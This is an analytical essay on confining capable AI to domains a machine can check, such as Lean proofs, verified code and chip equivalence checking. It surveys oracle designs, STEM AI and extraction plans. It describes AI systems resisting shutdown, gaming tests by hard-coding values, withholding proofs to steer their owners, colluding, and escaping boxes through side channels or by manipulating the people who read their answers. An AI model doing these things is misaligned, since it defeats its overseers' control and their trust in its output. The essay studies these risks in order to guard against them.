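# Confining capable AI to formally verifiable domains such as code, mathematics and hardware

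## What the strategy is and why it is proposed

Confinement is a proposed policy for using powerful AI systems before anyone knows how to make them reliably trustworthy. Under this policy, people accept mainly or only work that a simple program can check, such as proofs of theorems, software that comes with a proof of what it does, and designs for computer chips. They don't need to understand how the AI works, but the checking program must be short enough for them to read and trust. They reject any result that fails the check.

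In *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, de Moura (2026), chief architect of the programming language Lean, describes a small experiment with this approach. Kim Morrison, an engineer at the nonprofit that develops Lean, had Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose AI, rewrite the widely used compression library zlib in Lean. Claude's version was readable and passed the library's existing tests. Claude then proved that compressing any data smaller than one gigabyte, at any compression level, and decompressing the result returns the original data. Lean's checker checked and accepted each step of the proof, so nobody had to follow Claude's reasoning or judge its intentions. The gigabyte limit was an artifact of how Claude built the proof, and by June the version presented in Lean (2026) let the user choose the limit.

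An outsider, kirancodes, then tested the result in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, stripping out the theorems and having another Claude agent look for faults with fuzzers, programs that feed software malformed input. More than 105 million runs found no memory errors in the verified code and two bugs elsewhere. One was in the code that reads archive files, which nobody had proved anything about. The other was in Lean's runtime, the C++ code that every Lean program runs on and every Lean proof assumes is correct. The absence of memory errors in the verified code is a little less impressive than it sounds, since the theorem concerns round trips and Lean already rules out many such errors. The locations of the two bugs are more informative, because both were outside what the proofs covered.

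### The alignment problem

Confinement is meant to rely as little as possible on alignment, the work of giving an AI system the behaviour, goals and values that people intend for it. Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) define alignment in roughly this way in *The Singapore Consensus*, which sets out research priorities following a conference with participants from 11 countries. They add that current work focuses mostly on behaviour, which developers can observe. It is much harder to know whether good behaviour in tests reflects goals that will persist in other situations.

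In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares argued that such goals will not hold up by default, because capabilities generalize further than alignment. Once a system is able enough to master fields far from its training, he claimed, its skills will carry over to the new situations but its restraints will not. He reasoned that many different training tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, because those lessons share one simple logical structure, so a learning system tends towards them. Nothing comparably strong pushes the system to use that thinking for what its developers want. A capable system also has a reason to avoid shutdown whatever its goal is, which works directly against training it to accept shutdown. Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same claim that year, writing that reality "hits back" at a wrong belief but not at a goal that merely looks right on the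 test cases.

Soares's main evidence is an analogy with human evolution. Natural selection shaped human ancestors to pass on their genes, and gave them appetites that helped them do so. When their descendants became intelligent enough to pursue that goal directly, they kept following the appetites and invented condoms to avoid having children. Soares also imagines a company whose AI lets itself be switched off in every game and answers moral questions correctly. The staff conclude that alignment was easy, but then the AI's abilities leap and its shutdown training stops working.

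None of this is an experimental result, and the analogy has critics. Quintin Pope argued in 2023 that evolution provides no evidence for such a leap in AI, and Beren Millidge argued in 2024 that alignment probably generalizes further than capabilities do. Byrnes, in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse*, attributes part of the disagreement to different assumptions about how closely people will supervise the AI, and is mostly pessimistic himself. The case for confinement requires only a serious chance that Soares is right, because a way to accept an AI's work without relying on its goals would then be valuable. In a footnote, Soares calls the search for provable safety guarantees about general AI systems "silly", but he is criticizing proofs about the AI itself. Confinement requires proofs about the AI's output, which is a much smaller demand.

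### Specifications, proofs and checkers

A *specification* is a precise statement of what a program must do; in mathematics, it is the statement of the theorem. A *proof* is a chain of steps from agreed axioms to that statement, each justified by a fixed rule. A *proof checker* is a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. *Lean* is both a programming language and a proof assistant, meaning software in which people or AI systems write proofs for a machine to check. Lean checks proofs with a small core, the *kernel*, which does nothing else. The tools that help find proofs are outside the kernel, and the Lean manual points out that bugs in them therefore do not threaten the soundness of the whole system.

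Three lines of Lean, adapted from lecture slides by de Moura (2026), in *Lean*, show how a proof differs from a set of tests. The proof itself is left out:

```
def sum (n : Nat) : Nat := if n = 0 then 0 else n + sum (n-1)
#eval sum 4                               -- a test: prints 10
theorem sum_eq : 2 * sum n = n * (n+1)    -- a claim about every n
```

The top line defines a function that adds up the whole numbers from n down to 0. The middle line tests it on a single input. The bottom line is a specification, stated as a theorem that must hold for every n. If the function were replaced with one that always returns 10, the test would still pass, and a longer list of stored answers would be enough to pass additional tests. But the theorem would be false (at n = 1 it would read 20 = 2), so no valid proof of it could exist. For the original function, the theorem can be proved in two steps.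 At n = 0 both sides are 0. If the theorem holds for some n, then going up to n + 1 adds 2(n + 1) to the left side, which gives n(n + 1) + 2(n + 1) = (n + 1)(n + 2), as the theorem requires for n + 1.

The lazy programmer is a plausible example. De Moura says that a 100,000-line C compiler Anthropic built with a team of AI agents hard-codes values to pass its tests.

### From proof-carrying code to powerful AI

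The idea of accepting work from an untrusted source because it comes with a proof is thirty years old. *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) aimed to let an operating system run small programs from untrusted users at full speed inside its most sensitive part, the kernel (unrelated to Lean's kernel). The operating system publishes a safety policy, such as a rule that a program may touch only certain memory addresses. A fixed procedure computes a logical formula from the policy and the program's instructions, and this formula is provable only if the program obeys the policy. The user supplies the program with a proof of the formula, and the operating system checks the proof once, before the first run. The check took between 1 and 3 milliseconds for the network filters in the experiment. If someone tampers with the program or proof on the way, the altered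 version can pass the check only if the program still obeys the policy.

*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) applied this scheme to artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most cognitive work as well as people. It divides the job into four parts: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code and proving that the code meets the specification. Humans would keep control of the specification, with AI assistance. AI could do the other three parts but could not write the checker. The proposal goes well beyond confinement. Chips would run only code that comes with a proof, and DNA synthesizers would make only molecules that come with one, which would require a formal statement of what makes a molecule safe for people. But the proposal begins with requirements that are much easier to state, such as that nobody can get into a computer without valid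 credentials, and at that stage the two programmes are the same.

Tegmark and Omohundro call their approach the only path to controllable general AI. They support this claim with Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement true in all models of a theory has a proof. Because computers have finitely many states, they argue, a safety property without a proof must have a violation, and a strong enough adversary may find it. This is right in principle for a fully described finite machine, because one could check every state. It helps less in practice, because the proof may be far too long for anyone to find, a failed search for a proof does not show that there is a flaw, and the theorem does not establish that the formal description fits the physical machine. Tegmark and Omohundro also concede that an AI may need to reach the general level before it can turn what it knows into code,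 which some researchers think would be too late. Their fallback is to have a second AI take apart the first one's network and extract the algorithms.

Two years later, in *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) put the proposal more simply. He suggested that we stop planning to deploy the most powerful networks and have them write verified software instead. He gave the example of the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio working out a new way to fly a rocket to the space station. Nobody would put Bengio on board to steer; they would ask him to write the method as code, then verify the code. Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent networks can export a larger share of their knowledge this way. Song and colleagues say the technique also reduces capability, because not every skill can be programmed. A physicist can program a steering rule, for example, but not the process by which they recognise their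 own mother.

### The argument in five premises

Put in order, the case for confinement runs like this:

1. Checking a proof is easier than finding one.
2. A valid proof is valid whoever wrote it.
3. The author's motives therefore matter much less.
4. Enough valuable work fits a form that a machine can check.
5. The skills and habits that an AI acquires in such work do not undo the gain.

The list's claims about proofs are mathematical, with some caveats, but its claims about valuable work and about habits are empirical assumptions that no theorem will settle.

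Finding a proof is generally harder than checking one. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with the length allowed, as Tegmark and Omohundro note, while a checker for Metamath, another proof system, takes 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. Alan Turing showed that no machine can tell, for every formula, whether a proof of it exists (Yodaiken (2009), in *godels lost letter*, quotes the passage). If the length of the proof is capped, the search becomes finite, and whether some method could always do it quickly depends on the open problem known as P versus NP. Almost everyone expects the answer to be no, but nobody had been able to prove it, according to Scientific American's *Searching for Easy Answers to Hard Computational Questions*. Confinement would work with either answer because it relies on checking being fast, which is beyond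 dispute. If finding proofs turned out to be fast too, people would need the AI less and could trust the checker just as much.

A proof's validity does not depend on its author, almost by definition, because a proof is a string of symbols that either follows the rules or does not. Necula's *Proof-Carrying Code* contrasts this with a cryptographic signature, which shows only who wrote a program, even though trusted people make mistakes and occasionally act maliciously. The proof checker itself still has to be correct, and keeping it small helps. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (2002) describes a system in which all the code that a user must trust, including the statement of what counts as safe, is under 2,700 lines. Having several checkers also helps. Programmers have written independent proof-checking kernels for Lean in different languages, and a disagreement between two of them exposes a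 bug.

A checked proof makes its author's motives irrelevant only for the property in the specification. The author has as much room as before to cheat on everything else. One of Necula and Lee's network filters could respect every memory rule and still discard the wrong traffic. The zlib theorem, taken alone, would hold for a compressor and decompressor that both returned their input unchanged. A hostile author might also attack the computer that checks the proof. The Lean manual lists "unaligned AI" among the cases that call for its strictest procedure, which builds the proof inside a sandbox. So the more the specification captures of what people care about, the less the author's motives matter.

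Tegmark and Omohundro name computer security, privacy protocols and critical infrastructure as areas where the strategy could produce valuable work, and de Moura adds cryptography, compilers and databases. AI's current ability to do this work varies widely with the programming language. In his 2025 talk, Tegmark gave success rates between 27% and 82% for AI that writes both the program and its proof.

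The bet on skills and habits is the most vulnerable to Soares's argument. Byrnes observes that a proof assistant gives an AI unlimited, perfect judgements to learn from with no human in the loop, and that moral philosophy, law and military strategy have nothing like it. The fields that qualify for confinement are therefore also fields in which an AI can improve fastest on its own. If the improvement stays in those fields, developers can safely use a very strong system there, but if it spreads, the system may become dangerous while they look only at proofs.

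There are other doubts about the strategy. Someone has to write the specification, and a proof offers no protection if the specification is wrong. Every check also depends on a compiler, a runtime and hardware, any of which may be faulty. Some critics suspect that little important work can be formally checked. Others grant that plenty can, but doubt that mathematics and code alone could determine whether advanced AI turns out safely. A limit that allows code may restrict very little, since people do AI research in code. A developer who keeps to the limit also leaves the rest of the market to competitors who do not.

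## Deciding what to restrict: training, tasks or outputs

A developer can confine an AI by restricting its training, its tasks or its outputs. Restricting training means controlling what the AI learns from, and so what it can know. Restricting tasks means controlling what people ask it to do, and restricting outputs means controlling what may leave the computer it runs on. The zlib experiment restricted the task, but Claude had learned from ordinary human writing, and people received a whole readable program from it. Stricter designs would keep the AI ignorant of people, or let it output only a yes or a no. These designs differ in what people still have to take on trust about the AI.

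### A single yes or no

The strictest design comes from an imagined conversation between Alice, who wants a safe AI, and Bob, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. Alice first proposes an *oracle*, an AI that only answers questions. Bob objects that the AI's goals would have to include "do nothing except answer questions", which is hard to state formally. He also argues that an oracle would achieve less than an AI that acts in the world, and that a tiny gain in safety would not justify the loss.

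Alice then stops relying on the AI's goals and tries barriers. She proposes a sealed chamber on the Moon with a single radio link. Bob replies that the radio signal depends on currents in the computer's transistors, which the AI might learn to influence. She wraps the AI in three layers of simulation and tells it nothing about its hardware, but he answers that it can still manipulate the person who reads its replies. She withholds all information about humans, and he suspects it could deduce a lot about them from its own code. When she cuts the reply to a few bits, he points out that its timing carries information too, so she fixes the timing.

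By this point very little information can get out of the system, and Alice wants to ask the AI which of two policies would do more to solve the world's problems with AI. Bob refuses because nobody could trust the answer. An AI with bad goals could name whichever policy makes a hostile AI more likely later.

Alice's final version is the *Zermelo–Fraenkel provability oracle*, named after the standard axioms of set theory, from which mathematicians can derive nearly all ordinary mathematics. People choose a theorem in advance. The AI sends a proof to a checker, which outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 if it is not. Thermite then destroys the checker, so nobody sees the proof. Bob agrees that this might work, but he thinks the oracle is now useless.

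The policy question and the theorem both get one-bit answers, but the AI has much less freedom with the theorem. It can give either answer to the policy question, whichever is correct. For the theorem, it cannot produce a 1 without a valid proof, so it can only withhold a proof it could have given.

Bob says that most of MIRI's mathematical work is thinking up theorems rather than proving them, so Alice asks whether the AI could suggest some. For example, it might outline a "tiling agent", an AI that builds successors with the same goals as its own. Bob fears that such an outline would contain a hidden trick of decision theory that lets the AI take over.

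Letting the AI choose the theorem is more dangerous than having people choose it, even if every theorem comes with a valid proof. When people fix the theorem, every valid proof leads to the same output, but an AI that picks the theorem conveys information through its choice. Picking one theorem out of a million true ones conveys about 20 bits, and the outline of an AI design could convey many thousands. The proof guarantees that the theorem is true, but it does not show why the AI picked it or what will happen to people who build on it.

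### Getting a whole answer out one bit at a time

One-bit answers can be useful because people can ask for many of them. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, showed how in *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?* (2010). He imagined a hostile genie in a bottle, with a filter that tells the owner only whether the genie has supplied a valid proof. The owner can't safely read the proof, because even a correct proof of a famous conjecture could contain a hidden threat or trick. The filter accepts messages for ten minutes and always reports at the ten-minute mark, so the genie can't signal by its timing.

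The owner first asks for a proof one digit long, then two digits, and so on until a genie finds one. The owner then asks how the proof begins. Suppose the shortest proofs have three binary digits. If the genies find none that begins with 0, one that begins with 10, and none that begins with 100, the proof is 101. This method takes about two questions per digit. Christiano estimated that a more efficient search would need only about 80 questions for a proof a trillion digits long, although the last question has to let a whole message through.

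The owner ends up with the shortest proof, or the alphabetically first of the shortest if there are several, so an honest genie cannot influence which proof the owner gets. The scheme's weakness is that a "no" may mean only that the genie withheld a proof, whereas a "yes" requires a real one. If 111 were also a valid proof and the genie preferred it, the genie could steer the owner to it by falsely answering "no" to the question about 10.

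Christiano's remedy was to use a new genie for each question, freeing it into another world if it supplied a proof and destroying it if it did not. Readers objected that the genies might predict one another's behaviour and cooperate without communicating. Each would withhold honest proofs, even if that meant being destroyed, until one of them produced a proof that helped a genie escape. Christiano later added a note saying that the scheme does not work.

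### How a weak checker can test a strong prover

A later design, the *interactive-proof oracle*, makes the AI prove its "no" answers as well. A checker only reads an ordinary proof, but in an interactive proof, which Goldwasser and colleagues introduced in 1985, it also asks questions that the prover cannot predict. The prover may have unlimited computing power, while the checker needs only a modest amount and a source of random numbers. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) gives the two properties such a system must have. *Completeness* means that an honest prover can convince the checker of a true statement with high probability. *Soundness* means that no prover can convince it of a false one, except with small probability.

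Suppose an AI claims that two networks of dots joined by lines differ, meaning that no renaming of the dots turns one into the other. Trying every renaming would take far too long. Instead, the checker secretly picks one of the networks at random, shuffles the names of its dots and asks the AI which network it came from. A strong enough AI can always tell if the networks differ, but it has to guess if they are the same, because the shuffled copy could then have come from either. After 20 rounds, a false claim has less than a one in a million chance of passing.

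To show that no proof with certain properties exists, the AI needs a more general method. Mathematicians can build a formula that equals 1 for every string of digits that is such a proof and 0 for every other string. No such proof exists exactly when the formula's values over all strings add up to 0. There are too many strings for the checker to compute this sum itself, but it can detect a false claim about the total.

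For example, let f(x, y) = x + 2xy, where x and y can each be 0 or 1. The four values are 0, 0, 1 and 3, so the total is 4, but suppose the AI claims 5. The checker asks for the sum over y alone, written as a formula in x. The correct formula is 4x, which gives 0 + 4 = 4 when the checker adds its values at x = 0 and x = 1. To support its claim, the AI must send a different formula, such as 3x + 1, which gives 1 + 4 = 5. The checker then picks a random number for x, say 10, and asks the AI to justify the value 31, when the correct value is 40. The two formulas agree only at x = 1, so a random choice almost always leaves the AI with another false value to justify. The checker does the same with y, then computes f at the chosen point itself and finds that the AI's value is wrong.

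In the interactive-proof oracle, the AI communicates only with the checker, and only the checker's verdict leaves the box. This method works for every problem that a computer could solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it took. People could use it to extract a program or a chip layout as well as a proof, provided they can state the requirements mathematically. If they ask for the shortest answer, and the alphabetically first one if several are equally short, only one answer fits, so the AI can't steer them to another with a false "no".

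A confined AI can still refuse to answer, and its pattern of refusals might lead people from one question to the next until they reach a plan that the AI prefers. To prevent this, they could replace an AI that seems to be withholding answers, or commit in advance to a list of questions. But they can't tell from outside whether an AI is refusing or unable to answer, and a fixed list prevents them from using earlier answers to choose later questions.

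Convincing the checker could also be much harder than solving the problem itself, because the theorem behind the method limits the memory an honest prover needs but gives no useful limit on its time. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) proposes "doubly-efficient" interactive proofs for AI safety, which keep the work manageable for the honest prover as well as the checker but cover a narrower range of problems.

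Researchers have started to build small versions. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) describes the "self-proving models" of Amit and colleagues, in which a fixed program questions a trained model about each answer it gives. The paper notes that the classical guarantees assume a checker that carries out every check exactly. People make mistakes when they question an AI, so the guarantees don't apply to ordinary conversation.

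### Training only on science and mathematics

Both oracles are meant to be safe even if the AI has full knowledge of people and aims to harm them. *STEM AI* is meant to be safe because the AI has no knowledge of people. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes training a model purely on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. Developers would also use transparency tools, which are methods for working out what a neural network is computing, to make sure that the model never reasons about anything else. Such a model should be much worse at tricking people. But people would see its answers in full, and many of them, such as a new protein, would come without a formal proof.

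Hubinger judges each proposal on four criteria. One is *outer alignment*, which is whether people would like a model that pursued its training objective perfectly. He thinks STEM AI probably fails this criterion because the best possible solver of science problems, like almost any strongly goal-directed system, would have reasons to pursue aims that conflict with human interests.

*Inner alignment* concerns whether training produces a model that pursues the objective rather than some other goal. The hope is that a model that considers only its science problems won't form dangerous goals. Hubinger objects that such a model could still build another model that reasons about everything. He suggests either preventing the model from running its own goal-directed search or limiting that search to the current problem. Both might be easier in a model that has never had to represent humans, because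 humans are goal-directed.

*Training competitiveness* asks whether a leading team could use the method without losing its lead. In 2020 this depended on whether science would turn out to be harder than language for machine learning, which Hubinger left open. The zlib experiment used a general language model, which is some evidence that learning from human text has been the easier route to writing proofs as well.

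*Performance competitiveness* is whether the finished system could do what people want from advanced AI. Hubinger is torn on whether STEM AI could. Advances in protein folding or nanotechnology could bring enormous benefits, perhaps giving one group enough of a lead to work on safety without hurry. But STEM AI is the only one of his 11 proposals that cannot do alignment work, because aligning an AI with people requires thinking about people. The technology it produced might also make other advanced AI easier to build without making it easier to align.

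### The dispute over models of humans

Most of the reasons for keeping an AI ignorant of people come from *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), by Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant. Their main example is an AI that designs a city's transit system. If the AI knows nothing about what people find convincing, then people finding its design convincing is good evidence that the design is good, but if it has a detailed model of human approval, the design may merely look good. Kumar and Garrabrant describe this as losing an independent audit. They compare it to a student who studies past tests instead of the subject, and whose high score is therefore weaker evidence of knowing the subject.

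They also worry about ordinary bugs. If a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of an AI's objective, the AI will pursue the opposite of what people intended. This mistake is much worse when the objective describes human preferences than when it describes puzzles. A system with an accurate model of people would also need little change to use that model to manipulate them.

By 2021 Garrabrant had a different main reason, which he explained in a conversation with Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at DeepMind. He thought that after decades of work, people might be able to look inside an AI and tell whether it was thinking about physics or about humans. He saw no hope of telling whether an AI thinking about humans meant to help or manipulate them. Enforcing a ban on all thinking about humans would require only the first distinction.

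Shah replied that the ban also removes human oversight. When people judge how an AI reasons, and not just whether its answers are right, the AI inevitably learns about them from their judgements. Without such feedback it has to develop its own way of reasoning, through something like a rerun of evolution, and nobody may understand the result. Shah thought this might be acceptable for a system somewhat smarter than people, but a far smarter one that wanted resources would have a reason to find out about the outside world, and it could quickly learn about humans and then turn on them.

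Garrabrant and Shah disagreed partly about the odds of success. Garrabrant gave a "small but non-negligible" probability that AI without human models could save the world, and thought it worth studying because he expected every other plan to fail too. Shah thought plans with human oversight were over a hundred times more likely to work. But he also said that how much an AI models people depends far more on its task than on the source of its feedback, and he favoured steering AI towards physics and engineering and away from sales and marketing.

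That last point supports confining an AI without requiring that it be kept ignorant. Shah's objection about oversight applies to any AI that learns only from a proof checker, because a checker doesn't assess how the AI found the proof. This is acceptable for the two oracles, whose safety doesn't depend on the AI reasoning well or having good intentions, but it is a problem for STEM AI, whose safety does.

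### Whether useful engineering needs the human world

The researcher davidad argued in *side channels input versus output* that an AI with a specific task can be kept from knowing anything about people, under two conditions. The training data must be just as likely in a universe where silicon-based octopuses built the AI and atoms obeyed different laws. The computer must also be fully deterministic, with no clock, network access or randomness. A deterministic computation gives the same result wherever it runs, so the AI can learn only from its inputs. The first condition also covers Bob's worry about the AI reading its own code, because code written by humans is an input that contains many clues about people.

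Commenters suggested several ways information could leak. Rounding errors in a long sum can reveal how many processor cores shared the work, and some memory chips flip a bit when a program writes to nearby cells too often, which might serve as a crude clock. Another commenter suggested cosmic rays, which cause random memory errors. In response, davidad said that large computers suffer 0.2 to 20 memory faults per billion device-hours and that training GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, took 1 to 3 million device-hours, which implies at most 0.06 faults in the whole run. This reply on random errors is convincing, but the one on hardware bugs is less so, because it assumes that the machine computes the function it is meant to compute.

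The larger difficulty is how little such an AI might be able to do. Go meets davidad's conditions perfectly, because a program can learn it by playing against itself. A critic asked how the conditions would apply to designing faster computer chips. The AI would need to know how present-day factories work, what tools are for sale and how compilers behave. It would also need a description of what counts as a working chip, preferably with some discussion of the trade-offs. A really capable AI would also be expected to buy the land, negotiate with suppliers and apply for permits. Only a few narrow parts of the job would be the same in the octopus universe.

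Defenders of the approach concede that this may be a serious drawback, and want experiments to find out how much a boxed AI can do. People could also isolate the narrow problems themselves. An engineer who knows the factory can turn one step into a pure optimization problem, such as arranging a million components to keep the wires between them as short as possible, and do the rest of the job without the AI. Davidad suggests compromising on the data by including a simulated world of randomly shaped solid objects that obey Newton's laws. This would teach the AI some practical engineering but increase the risk.

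Kumar and Garrabrant admit that even abstract problems contain some information about whoever set them. The published Lean libraries, for example, include names and comments that people wrote for other people. A developer could remove these and generate problems with a program, but the choice of which theorems are worth proving would still reflect human interests.

### Training a general AI and keeping it undeployed

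Developers trained the leading AI systems on huge amounts of human writing, and later training on pure mathematics does not remove the knowledge those systems gained from it. A developer could train a new system without that writing, but the system would lack everything the writing teaches. Anyone who wants to confine existing systems can therefore restrict only their tasks and outputs.

This only partly weakens the case for confinement, because a proof checker provides what Kumar and Garrabrant wanted, an audit that an AI could not corrupt by using what it knows about the auditor. That knowledge becomes useful to the AI wherever a person reads what it wrote, such as a comment in the code, an explanation of the proof or a suggested change to the specification.

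Tegmark's plan, in which neural networks write verified software but are never deployed themselves, starts from a general system of this kind. Tegmark and Omohundro consider networks too messy inside to verify easily, and argue that replacing them with ordinary programs need not make the result slower or weaker. Networks are good at learning because small changes to their settings produce small changes in their behaviour, so training can improve them step by step, whereas a search through all possible programs has no such guide. Once training has found a good algorithm, conventional code can run it as efficiently.

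It is unclear how much of a network's knowledge people can extract in this way. Tegmark reported in 2025 that AI success at proving existing code correct had risen from 68% to 96% in a year, and that his group was trying to verify the messaging app Signal. These results are encouraging for software that people already know how to specify, but they are not evidence about abilities that exist only inside a network, where the plan's potential gains are largest.

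Under this plan, the AI also outputs far more than an oracle does. Many different programs can satisfy the same specification, and the AI chooses which one people get. In principle, people could remove that choice by using the interactive-proof method to ask for the shortest program that meets the specification, but nobody knows a practical way to do this. In practice, they have to rely on the specification and on limits to what the finished program can access. Even if nobody deploys the network itself, it still has to run while it learns and writes the code, so it needs a secure box during that time, as the oracles do.

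| Design | Limit on training | Limit on tasks and outputs | What people must still assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provability oracle | None | One bit about a theorem that people chose | The box holds, and a withheld proof does no harm |
| Interactive-proof oracle | None | Verdicts on mathematical questions, which can add up to a whole answer | The box holds, the AI can afford to play the prover, and its refusals do not steer people |
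| Hubinger's STEM AI | Only abstract science, engineering and mathematics | Only problems in those fields, with answers in full | The AI stays ignorant of people and does not build another AI that isn't |
| Kumar and Garrabrant's AI without human models | As little information about people as possible | Tasks that people can state without describing themselves | The tasks reveal little about people, and reasoning learned without human oversight is safe |
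| Tegmark's extraction plan | None | Verified programs come out, and the network stays undeployed | The box holds during training and extraction, the AI can express what it knows as code, and the specification covers what matters |

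## Deciding which domains qualify as machine-checkable

Most of these designs work only where a machine can check the AI's results, so anyone who adopts confinement has to decide which fields allow that. Four questions settle it:

1. Is there a formal language in which people can state the field's claims exactly?
2. Is there a sound checker, meaning one that never accepts a false claim?
3. Can people afford to run the check?
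4. Does the specification capture what people want?

A field must pass every test to qualify. Moral philosophy has no formal language for most of its claims. A trained classifier that predicts whether code is safe is not a sound checker, because it will sometimes pass unsafe code. Chess fails only because of the computation required. The claim "White can force a win from the opening position" is exact, and a simple program could in principle settle it by following every line of play, but no computer could finish the search. City transit planning fails because a specification can leave out something important. A program can easily check that the average journey takes under 30 minutes, but a plan could meet that target and still cut off a whole district.

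The specification question covers assumptions as well as goals. Russell, Dewey and Tegmark (2015) point out in *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* that a theorem about a system's behaviour has the form "if the surroundings satisfy these assumptions, the behaviour satisfies these requirements". A valid proof can therefore mislead people if an assumption is false in the real world, or if they wrote the wrong requirement, which is a large problem in itself.

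### Finding an answer and checking it

Solving a *satisfiability problem* can be much harder than checking a proposed solution. The problem consists of variables that can each be true or false, and clauses that each list alternatives, at least one of which must hold. *qSAT* (2024) gives the small example "(a or b) and (a or c)", which anyone can satisfy by making a true. With 300 variables there are 2^300 possible assignments, or about 2 × 10^90. A computer that tried a billion billion every second would need more than 10^64 years to try them all. But a program can check a proposed assignment in one pass through the clauses. For 1,300 clauses with three alternatives each, that takes at most 3,900 lookups.

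Real solvers use much cleverer methods than this and handle many problems with far more variables, but nobody knows a method that is fast on every problem.

When a SAT solver reports that no assignment satisfies a set of clauses, it has to supply a proof, because there is no assignment to check. For example, suppose the clauses are "a or b", "a or not b" and "not a". Whichever value b has, the first two force a to be true, so the solver can add the clause "a". That contradicts "not a" and leaves an empty clause, which nothing can satisfy. *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026) describes specialised solvers that work this way. A checker tests any assignment they find against the original clauses, and a "no" comes with a log of added clauses that ends in the empty one. Some of the solvers return "unknown" when a problem is beyond them. Each step of the log is easy to check, but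 the log can be enormous, and nobody knows a proof format that keeps it short for every problem. An assignment can therefore be quick to check, while a proof that none exists may be too long to check in practice.

### A ladder of checks

Few fields offer a proof for everything, and people use weaker checks for the rest. Here they are in order, from the strongest to the weakest:

| Check | What a pass establishes | Typical use |
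|---|---|---|
| Kernel-checked proof | The statement follows from the axioms, in every case it covers | Formalized mathematics, verified software |
| Model checking and equivalence checking | A rule holds in every state a design can reach, or two designs always agree | Chip design |
| Property tests | A general rule held on many generated inputs | Careful software |
| Unit tests | Chosen inputs gave the expected outputs | Ordinary software |
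| Benchmark metric | The system scored well on a sample of tasks | Machine learning |
| Human grading | A person approved of the result | Essays, strategy, advice |

Only kernel-checked proof, model checking and equivalence checking cover every case. I rank the last two lower because people must trust the large programs that perform them, unless the program also produces a proof that a small checker can verify.

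Testing checks only the cases that are run. Murray and van Oorschot (2018), in *BP: Formal Proofs, the Fine Print and Side Effects*, make this point about fuzzing, which is close to property testing. Fuzzing rules out a fault only if the test reached every state the software will reach in use, and they consider the chance of that vanishingly small for any non-trivial program.

The risk of testing a program instead of proving it safe depends on who wrote it. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, generated 2.2 million random programs and ran each for a fixed number of steps to see whether it performed a forbidden operation. An eight-step test missed none of the unsafe programs that were four instructions long, but it missed 30.2% of those with 24 instructions. A 128-step test was enough to catch every unsafe random program, whatever its length. But a hostile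 author who knows the limit can have the program wait until step 129 to perform the forbidden operation, so relying on tests instead of proof is much riskier when the author is an untrusted AI.

Human grading ranks lowest because it leaves an author the most room to mislead the grader. However, it is the only check in the ranking that can catch a fault nobody thought to specify.

Mathematics is at the top of the ladder when both the statement and the proof are written in a language such as Lean. A proof in ordinary prose is at the bottom because it depends on human referees. Ordinary software falls at various levels, and even parts of the same program can differ. In the zlib experiment, the compression code had a proof, but the code that reads archive files did not.

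Machine-learning code is also only partly machine-checkable. A programmer can prove that a routine multiplies matrices correctly, but the trained network's behaviour depends on its training data, and developers mostly judge it by benchmarks. Russell and colleagues argue that proof is harder here because people define the correctness of traditional software against a known machine, whereas an AI system often acts in surroundings that its designer only partly understands. Statistical learning theory offers guarantees, but mostly for unrealistically simple settings, and even these can require prohibitively many examples.

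Chip design does unusually well. Engineers check much of it by model checking and equivalence checking, and prove some of the arithmetic outright.

### How chip makers check a circuit

Engineers usually start from a trusted description of a circuit, the *golden design*, and have software rewrite it into a smaller or faster version. Equivalence checking shows whether the two versions give the same outputs for every input.

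The method turns the question of whether two circuits are equivalent into a satisfiability problem. The checking tool feeds the same inputs to both circuits and connects each pair of matching outputs to an XOR gate, which outputs 1 exactly when its two inputs differ. It then combines the results so that the whole assembly, called a *miter*, outputs 1 if any pair differs. A solver looks for an input that makes the miter output 1. If it finds one, engineers have an input that demonstrates the fault. If it proves that none exists, the circuits are equivalent.

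Suppose the golden design computes "a and (b or c)". The version "(a and b) or (a and c)" always agrees with it, so the solver finds no input on which the two differ. If the rewriting software drops a term and produces "(a and b) or c", the solver can return a = 0, c = 1, for which the golden design outputs 0 and the new circuit outputs 1. An engineer could check all eight combinations of three inputs by hand. A unit that takes two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 combinations, so the solver has to exploit the structure of the circuits.

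Checking that two circuits are equivalent is harder when one has been heavily rewritten, because rewriting removes the internal points where they match. The many XOR gates in arithmetic and cryptographic circuits also make it harder, since an XOR gate's output is undetermined until every input is set, whereas a single 0 fixes the output of an AND gate. Zhu, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Miter-Aware LUT Mapping*, reduced some of these difficulties by keeping matching parts aligned when building the miter, the circuit that combines the two for comparison, and by treating groups of XOR gates as simultaneous equations. The solver CaDiCaL then finished 1,723 of their test problems instead of 1,530, and its time score, which penalises unsolved problems, fell by 92%. How practical it is to check problems in a field can therefore change when the same problems are stated in a better way.

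The golden design may itself be wrong, so engineers also compare circuits with more abstract references. *Equivalence Checking a Floating-point Unit against a High-level C Model (Extended Version)* (2016) compares parts of the arithmetic unit in an ARM graphics chip with a C program that follows IEEE 754, the standard for computer arithmetic with fractions. *EquivFusion* (2026) presents a tool for making such comparisons from an algorithm down to a list of gates.

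Circuits with memory need more than this, because their behaviour also depends on earlier inputs. A *model checker* starts from the reset state and explores every state the design can reach, looking for one that breaks a rule, such as "two devices never control the same wire at once".

### What the Pentium bug changed

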